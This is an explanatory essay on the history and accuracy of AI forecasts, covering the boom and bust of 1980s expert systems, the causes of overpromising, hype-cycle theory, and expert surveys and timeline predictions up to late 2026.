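The industry's favourite example was XCON, also called R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX computers in many configurations. XCON took a customer's requirements and worked out which parts the factory should assemble, and how. The first version had 480 rules. XCON cut months off delivery times by removing a long stage of review and testing. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

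The rules needed constant attention, though, so companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire scarce specialists of a different kind to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, well below the savings that DEC reported. The size of the staff is often cited as evidence of failure, but it doesn't show that the systems failed at DEC. Few other companies saved enough to justify such a staff. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 expert systems saving an estimated $10 million a year in total, or roughly $100,000 each, which would not have paid for many specialists.

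According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the late 1980s, including robots, vision systems and special hardware. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

### Japan's plan, the American reply and Cyc

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He warned that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored much of the support AI had lost after the Lighthill report. Europe responded with a joint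 research scheme, ESPRIT.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It persuaded Congress to fund the program by promising military uses, and one of the test cases was a self-driving land vehicle. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. The Dartmouth proposers had held nearly the opposite view in 1955.

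DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Its speech recognition work went well, but other parts of the program disappointed, and general budget cuts under President Reagan made things worse. The agency's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet", according to a program history that Haigh quotes, and turned to high-speed numerical computing. Carnegie Mellon's part of the vehicle research became a foundation for later driverless cars.

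Cyc was the most ambitious project of the decade. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected the system to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. An industrial consortium that had formed to counter Japan paid for the work until 1994, when a private company took over. Cyc now has some 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn the rest on its own. Haigh suggests this was partly because it is impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge.

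### The 1984 warning

Researchers saw the trouble coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He described a worst case for the next five years and said that some people already called it the "AI Winter". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described", but comparing McDermott's scenario with events point by point gives a more mixed result.

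| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles do not work | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and let the program fade, but kept funding speech recognition |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan quits computing at once | The project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s, and Japan stayed in computing |
| Every start-up fails | Many failed, but some did well, such as Gensym, founded in 1986 |
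| Large companies lose interest | Most could not keep up the investment, though some still reported large savings in the 1990s |
| Nobody can get money for AI | AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Researchers rename their projects | Some users switched to "knowledge-based systems", and neural network research went on as "machine learning" |

McDermott thought neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves to keep both unlikely.

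Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closest to explaining what went wrong. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups, in many cases with people who had just read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to produce less than their managers hoped, and the managers to complain to senior people in government. Haigh likewise blames the collapse of the software market on companies' struggle to build the skills they needed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly forecast a "shakeout" among expert-system companies and makers of AI machines, but expected the government to keep paying. XCON's designer doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI and thought they would instead become better informed.

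An audience member asked the panel to name expert systems that had succeeded in operation in the past five years, because XCON was "fast becoming ancient history". XCON's designer named several but admitted he did not know how much money the ones outside DEC were saving. Three years later, the market for Lisp machines collapsed when ordinary desktop computers began to do the same work.

The bust of the late 1980s was deeper and broader than anything in the 1970s. At its peak, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence", but the use of both fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 writers mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. Still, expert systems themselves remained in use. The National Research Council cites estimates from 1997 of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems and a North American market of about $250 million a year.

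### Did anyone promise human-level AI in the 1980s?

Muehlhauser thinks the 1980s were mostly not a second failed promise of human-level AI, though the track-record argument depends on their being one. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two from Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. *Fortune* magazine asked in 1982 whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, but spent most of the article on how hard even narrow programs were to build. Two years later it reported that expert systems likely to improve on human experts would be "very specialized and very few".

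Some evidence points the other way. Mitchell describes Strategic Computing as funding for "progress into general AI", and Lenat's hopes for Cyc went far beyond a narrow product. Some customers also misunderstood what they were buying. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that expert systems contained everything a person knew. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the man said, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

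Muehlhauser's reading fits most of the record better, because most of what companies sold and governments bought was software for particular jobs. The bust is good evidence that businesses can misjudge how much a working demonstration will cost to maintain, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them.

### Is there a cycle, and is this the next turn?

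If the first winter was not a general collapse, only one clear boom and bust remains, which is too few to establish a regular cycle. Setbacks in particular fields or countries were more common. Funding for machine translation fell after the ALPAC report, neural networks lost support after 1969, and British AI shrank after 1973 while the ACM's AI group was growing. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rise and fall, and its history as many overlapping waves of hype. It also found that the histories it compared entirely omitted the wave of enthusiasm for software agents and for a web that machines could interpret. The number of booms a historian counts depends partly on which techniques they include in AI.

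The present boom resembles that of the 1980s in some ways. Then as now, governments feared a foreign rival, AI specialists were scarce and expensive, and companies experimented before they knew whether the tools would be profitable. By 1988 nearly every major American corporation was using or investigating expert systems, so widespread trials don't rule out a bust. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

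The AI industry is far larger now than in 1988, when all of it was worth "billions". Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. About 93% of it came from data centres. Nvidia also made a net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter, but this reflects what its customers are willing to spend on chips, not what they earn from them. The makers of Lisp machines also had eager customers until cheaper computers replaced their product.

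LLMs also differ from expert systems in a way that bears on why the earlier boom failed. An expert system did one job, and someone had to write and maintain its rules by hand. An LLM learns from text, and one model can serve millions of customers in different trades, so a company can start using it without hiring a knowledge engineer. The company still has to check the output and change how its staff work, which may explain today's disappointing profit figures. Companies that build LLMs are also promising more and raising far more money than the expert-system companies did. They openly aim at human-level AI, as the field's founders did in the 1960s. Investors could lose a great deal if human-level AI takes longer than they expect, even if the models already in use remain as valuable to their users as XCON was to DEC.

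## Why has AI been overpromised so often?

Researchers have been too optimistic about symbolic programs, neural networks and expert systems, so the faults of one technology can't explain the pattern. Part of the explanation is that people misjudge what early successes mean. They also have reasons to promise too much, and bold forecasts are more likely than cautious ones to reach the public.

### Mistaking a success for a first step

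Bar-Hillel's point that machine translation researchers had solved the easiest problems first also applies to AI as a whole. Hubert Dreyfus borrowed Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that every improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

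The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon devised over Christmas 1955, is a good example. It searched through possible steps in a proof, using rules of thumb to drop unpromising ones, and did surprisingly well on textbook theorems. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, applied similar techniques to other kinds of problem, with disappointing results. Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM) that such demonstrations stayed in textbooks for generations as apparent proofs of concept, although the techniques worked only in very specific situations.

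However, a first success can be a real first step if the method behind it also works on harder problems. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and aircraft crossed the Atlantic sixteen years later. Mitchell puts this fallacy first on her list of four, and her examples have turned out differently from one another. Journalists hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, but its chess techniques were of little use for anything else. People also called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Developers trained its successors in much the same way, with more computing power and further kinds of training, and these models can do a far wider range of tasks. The description has held up well so far, but that doesn't show that the same method will lead all the way to general intelligence.

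### Mitchell's other three fallacies

People also tend to judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for them. But tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. A forecaster who makes this mistake sees a computer master chess and concludes that it will soon manage the things any child can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". But a person can see in less than a second that a friend is upset or that a pile of plates is about to fall, and the brain does a great deal of unconscious work in that time.

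The same mistake can make people too pessimistic if they assume that advanced mathematics will be as hard for a machine as it is for them. What is hard for machines also changes over time. In 2021 Mitchell included "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines, but LLMs now converse fluently.

Mitchell's third fallacy concerns misleading names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed his colleagues for "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" or labeling data "GOAL". The program would do exactly the same thing if the loop were called "G0034". But people who read "UNDERSTAND" may conclude that the program understands something, when the programmer only hoped it would. McDermott advised programmers to use the meaningless name and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood.

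*Truly Part of You* repeats one of his examples. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second symbol G1073, a reader can learn almost nothing from the link, and the computer could learn no more than that even with the original name.

Mitchell found the same habit in modern publicity. In 2011 an IBM executive said that the company's Watson system could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". A doctor who had read them all, in the ordinary sense, would know a great deal about treating patients. IBM later lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. The names of tests can mislead too. After programs outscored people on tests with names such as "Reading Comprehension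 Dataset", one headline said that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Some programs had found statistical shortcuts to the right answers without acquiring the skill the test was named after. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that today's human-like vocabulary for AI helps produce the misunderstandings on which hype depends.

McDermott's renaming test only removes a bad reason for thinking that a program understands. It doesn't show that the program fails to understand. If an anatomist replaced every label on a diagram of the human brain with a serial number, nothing on the page would look like understanding either. The better test is what the system can do in situations that are new to it.

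McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself. Another, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, was to treat a list of the faults in version one of a program as if it were version two. Once the researcher publishes the list, the problem looks solved and nobody else wants to work on it.

Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. It encourages people to forecast human-level AI by asking when computers will match the brain's capacity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reasoned that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections. The largest networks then had only billions, but he was "sure the hardware people will fix that". If intelligence also depends on a body and emotions, such forecasts leave out part of what engineers have to build and will be too early.

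Mitchell's fourth fallacy is a mistake only if intelligence depends on a body, which is the point in dispute in the embodiment argument. The other three are mistakes even if disembodied AI can do everything. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a March 2021 talk in which she listed a fifth fallacy, treating intelligence as something "pure" that can exist apart from an agent's particular goals, biases and limitations. This too is a mistake only if intelligence depends on a body.

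### Sponsors, investors and a valuable name

Mistakes last longer when the people making them benefit from them. In the 1960s ARPA was the biggest funder of computing projects in the United States, and a researcher with one main sponsor has a strong reason to promise what that sponsor wants. The agency later had the same incentive when it asked Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

Researchers who depended on a sponsor did not always exaggerate. In its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, the laboratory that Minsky had helped to found asked for money but admitted that existing programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child" when a task required any understanding of space, time or people's desires. This admission is another reason to doubt the forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970.

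The name "artificial intelligence" has been valuable in itself. McCarthy later wrote that he had invented it partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and having to argue with its founder, Norbert Wiener. Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on AI as a brand, says the name has helped to sell research projects to funding agencies, degree programmes to students and, during booms, start-up companies to investors. The name let researchers justify even a small project with limited goals as a step towards a thinking machine. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies.

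The name can also be a liability. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Researchers working on neural networks preferred terms such as "machine learning" for years, and took up the old name only after their programs began to succeed. Haigh's explanation is that "large language model" sounds technical, whereas everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films. He thinks this familiarity makes predictions of superhuman machines more plausible to the public.

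Governments paid for most AI research in the twentieth century, but investors now pay for much of it. An investor can lose only what they put in but might gain many times that, so a small chance of human-level AI can be worth more to them than a modest product that will almost certainly work. That gives company founders a reason to talk about human-level AI. In 2024, according to Haigh, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected superhuman general intelligence within four or five years. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, expected it within one or two.

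Journalists gain readers from such claims and may leave out the qualifications, as happened with Rosenblatt's perceptron. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) identifies several storylines in the hype about ChatGPT, including the uncanny chatbot, the battle between technology giants and the choice between apocalypse and salvation. A reporter can tell any of these stories without checking whether the predicted dates are plausible.

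### How a promise recruits money and people

Sociologists who study expectations point out that a promise about technology can change what happens next. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that this effect matters most when a technology needs investment but has not yet shown its practical value. Nerlich (2017) describes how people who portray the future in a certain way prompt others to take actions, such as investing, that "pull those futures into the present".

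Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe a "promise-requirement cycle". Researchers make a vague promise, and sponsors who believe it provide money and a protected space in which the work doesn't yet have to pay for itself. In return, the promise becomes a requirement. The promise of DARPA's self-driving vehicle, for example, helped to win money from Congress and then became a test that the program failed. Later driverless cars built on some of the research, so the promise did help to bring about what it described, though not by the predicted date.

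Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this approach to two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On this view, presenting a future with advanced AI as almost settled attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which help the companies build that future. Hanna writes in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI have also affected policy, helping to motivate Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate then removed the moratorium.

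Promises about AI can help fulfil themselves by attracting money and talented people, but only if the method works. Japan's Fifth Generation project missed its goals despite government backing. Still, when a company forecasts the progress of its own technology, it is partly trying to attract the resources to make the forecast come true, which is a good reason not to read the forecast as a neutral estimate.

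### Is the hype cycle a law?

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, sells a well-known chart called the "hype cycle", which its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It shows expectations of a new technology rising quickly to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", then falling into a "Trough of Disillusionment" when, in Gartner's description, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. Expectations then climb a "Slope of Enlightenment" as organisations learn how to use the technology, and level off at a "Plateau of Productivity".

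Fenn first meant the chart as a warning to buyers, as she explains in interviews for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*. Companies later used it to time their investments, and some look for technologies just leaving the trough. If enough companies do this, they help produce the recovery shown on the chart.

The evidence that technologies regularly follow Gartner's hype cycle is weak. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the theories behind it and analysed Gartner's charts from successive years. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. Expectations have no natural unit, so analysts have a lot of freedom in placing a technology on the curve. The chart also makes recovery look normal, although some technologies never recover. Every company that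 tried to commercialise the Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed, has shut down, as Brooks notes in the August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*.

Excitement followed by disappointment is common, and AI in the 1980s is a clear case. But nobody can tell from a chart of this pattern whether today's LLMs are near a peak, or how far expectations would fall after one.

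### Who makes forecasts, and which ones survive

Published forecasts could predict AI too soon even if every forecaster reasoned well and had nothing to sell. People who expect AI soon are more likely to make a career of it, so experts are selected for optimism. A researcher who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to announce it than one who expects it in a hundred, and an editor has more reason to print it. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, distant dates outnumbered near ones, but people remember the early predictions from that period.

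AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that two of these biases make the median predicted date earlier. Drawing forecasts from a group selected for optimism shifts it by about two decades, and using voluntary public statements instead of survey answers shifts it by less than one decade. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that who makes the forecast matters more than whether they volunteered it.

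A popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that forecasters predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, perhaps because they hope to see it or to escape death through it. It is named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true, predicted dates would cluster shortly before each forecaster's likely death, and older forecasters would give nearer dates than younger ones.

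The famous early forecasts don't fit the Maes-Garreau law well. This is the idea that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. Simon was born in 1916 and expected machines that could do any human work by 1980, when he would turn 64. Minsky's "generation" would have ended when he was between 65 and 70. Good was also born in 1916, and his central guess in 1959 was 1979, when he would turn 63. Only his 1970 forecast of about 1994 fell near the end of an ordinary lifespan. Three forecasters are too few to settle the matter, but AI Impacts also concluded that the law probably has no substantial effect on forecasts of human-level AI.

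AI Impacts did find weak evidence that forecasters favour dates about twenty years away. This could explain why the law seems plausible, since a forty-year-old who says "twenty years" is usually naming a date within their own lifetime. Twenty years is also convenient for a forecaster, because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. However, AI Impacts found little evidence that bias explains the preference.

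### Brooks's four time scales

A forecaster can be right about the technology and still predict the wrong date by confusing different kinds of progress. Brooks distinguishes four kinds, each with its own speed.

| What happens | How long it takes | One of Brooks's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research turns an idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks needed about sixty years of research to reach today's LLMs |
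| Hype spreads | Often less than a year or two | San Francisco's buses had no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and by August 2026 most of their AI advertisements were for agents |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969, and Microsoft adopted Linux, a free version of it, in 2012 |
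| The technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, commercial aviation and shipping containers |

Brooks writes that once a laboratory technology is solid, a "gold rush" often follows, with major variations on the same idea appearing every six months or so. People who assume the technology will spread at the same speed expect businesses to change within a year or two and the economy soon after. People made this mistake with expert systems, which were supposed to let companies lay off their workers.

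One objection is that software may now spread much faster. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay suggested that a change that once took fifty years might now take ten. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and wanted to live at a special moment.

Brooks's reply is too hasty. ChatGPT spread within weeks because people could open it on computers and phones they already owned. Linux is a poor comparison, since adopting an operating system means replacing the one that everything else runs on. Brooks is more convincing about organisations. He points out that copying software costs nothing, but many businesses wait to see how others get on, or don't want to change how they work. AI might shorten this stage too, if it can do much of the work of rewriting old software and redesigning procedures. Past technologies such as electric motors are weak evidence here,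 because they could not redesign the factories that used them.

### Sceptics have motives too

Even if Brooks's remark about what his reader wanted to believe were accurate, it would not show that the reader was wrong. Similarly, AI companies' incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence and to give little weight to bare assertions, but their claims may still be true.

Sceptics also have something to gain. Hanna's article recommends *The AI Con*, a book she co-wrote. Haigh writes that "Critical AI", the academic study of AI's harms and pretensions, also has the qualities of a brand. The council that commissioned the Lighthill report may have had a motive too, but Lighthill was still right to doubt the dates researchers gave him.

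People can dismiss almost any claim about AI by questioning the motives of whoever makes it. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts, many of them senior managers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Haigh treats this as "critihype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that inflates the importance of its target. On this reading, executives are advertising their products both when they promise wonders and when they warn of disaster. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

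Altman stood to gain a lot in 2021 when he predicted that within decades computer programs would do "almost everything", including making new scientific discoveries. The broader prediction has still not come true, but by 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the part about discoveries came true well within his deadline.

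## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and do they err in one direction?

Altman's forecast about scientific discoveries came true well before his deadline, while Simon's forecast about chess came true thirty years after his deadline. Selected examples like these can make AI forecasters look too cautious or too optimistic. Large collections of forecasts and surveys that ask many researchers the same questions give a fairer picture.

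Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to grade, though. Until someone builds it, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be proved wrong, and all of those were too early. Nobody can tell which forecasts are too late until it exists. Forecasts of smaller milestones, such as writing a good school essay, can turn out too early or too late, so they are a better test of whether forecasters err in one direction.

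### Ninety-five predicted dates

In the earliest survey of experts, conducted in 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers to have the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years (by 1992), 32% said in 20 to 50 years (by 2022) and 42% said later. If no computer had adult human intelligence by 2022, nearly six in ten respondents were too optimistic, and the rest could still be right. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey until 2005, so there is no known comparable record of what researchers expected during the boom in expert systems.

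Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 public predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year by which they thought AI was as likely as not. The dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. These are the main evidence for the complaint that AI is always twenty years away.

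Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions might well suffer from the same faults. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction from 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 47 years. The failed group therefore leaves out any early forecaster who said "a century". The other 80 predictions named dates that had not yet passed, so the collection mostly can't show how accurate the forecasters were.

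Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to expect poor accuracy that doesn't depend on their data. Research on expertise suggests that people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in 2040 gets no such quick feedback. Some progress takes only money and hard work, and project managers can often estimate how long that will take. But if human-level AI needs new ideas, nobody knows how to predict when they will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. It was solved in November 2026, with the help of AI, and nobody in 2012 could have worked out that date.

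### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's intuition, without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 predictions with that label as coming from experts and the other 33 as coming from non-experts, but the data didn't record who was an expert.

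An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be classed as a non-expert, as happened to Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was classed as an expert. Five people, including Brooks and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong compared the predictions again using four groups that made more sense.

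| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build human-level AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, as one would expect if optimists choose that work. AI Impacts (2015) cleaned up the same data and found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups were small, with 13 and 16 people.

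After the correction, the forecasts still disagree widely, and there is still some clustering at 10 to 25 years ahead, though it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers. The claim that expertise makes no difference to the predicted date no longer holds. The new figures show that experts give different dates from non-experts, but not that their forecasts are more accurate.

Muehlhauser also found that the collection draws mostly on a few circles of people. Of the 65 individual forecasts he sorted from the cleaned-up version, 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviewees were a varied group, but most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and contractors working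 with MIRI had assembled the collection. People with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts. Predicting AI in "twenty years" may therefore be more common in these circles than among AI researchers in general.

### When experts were too slow

Surveys avoid part of this problem because the organisers decide whom to ask. In 2016 Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. In 2022 she put the same questions to a mostly different group. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of answers with what had happened by June 2023. For each milestone, the table shows the year by which the median respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it.

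| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a history essay for high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
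| Beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 experts did well. By Alexander's count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, so they did not err mainly in one direction. The only prediction they were 90% sure of and got wrong was that AI would have mastered *Angry Birds*.

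The 2022 experts did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before the experts' median date, and none arrived on time or late. For eight of the nine, the experts had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. Some had already happened when the experts answered. An AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the experts did not expect this until 2027. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, met five milestones that they had thought were four to ten years away.

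The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates how far the experts erred in one direction, however. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence, because the experts had thought such early arrivals very unlikely. They were also poor at judging which milestones would come first. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no better than chance.

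Alexander's explanation is that many experts were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. Experts who were tracking the technology would have kept the same dates in both surveys unless they learned something new, while those who gave the same number of years each time would have pushed their dates six years later. The median slip was three years. If a milestone arrives in 2023, a respondent who always says "six years" will have been off by one year in the 2016 survey and by five in the 2022 survey.

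The wording of the question also had a large effect. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead about every occupation, the median was 2138. The medians would not have differed by 77 years if respondents had held a settled view of the future.

Mathematics produced the biggest errors. The 2016 experts expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, in 2051. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 AI had solved famous open problems, so it could prove theorems fit for top journals forty years before the 2016 experts expected and eleven years before the 2022 experts did.

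The forecasts tend to be too late for tasks that people find hard and too early for some that people find easy, which fits Moravec's paradox. For example, the 2016 experts expected AI to prove new theorems decades later than it did, while their forecast for folding a shirt was too early.

Forecasts for 2025 also missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own detailed scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this estimate to 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in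 the scenario. Respondents to a separate survey, AI 2025, also overestimated the year-end score on the software test, predicting 88% against an actual 81%, and predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies went on to earn.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Three sets of forecasts from 2026 give very different impressions of how close human-level AI is. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2027 scenario. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of Anthropic staff and American adults.

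| Source | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
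| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | AI that can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect it by 2030 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by a median gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The experts' other answers imply about 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

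Anthropic's question was not about human-level AI, since a system could make one great discovery and still be unable to do most jobs. The company's staff also have a stake in the answer and may have joined because they expected rapid progress. But according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed about how fast it would improve.

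Different definitions can't explain most of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The project forecasts AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything. That is, if anything, a harder standard of ability than the panel's, yet the project expects AI to meet it decades sooner. The panel's definition adds conditions on price and on sale to the public, and its members would need time to agree that a system had qualified, which might explain a delay of a few years.

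Some of the gap may come from when each group answered. The panel finished in May, while the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November, mainly because of a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Most of the several other methods Lifland and colleagues used pointed to late 2027 or 2028 for AI that could replace a company's best researchers, but much of their confidence depends on this single uncertain estimate from METR.

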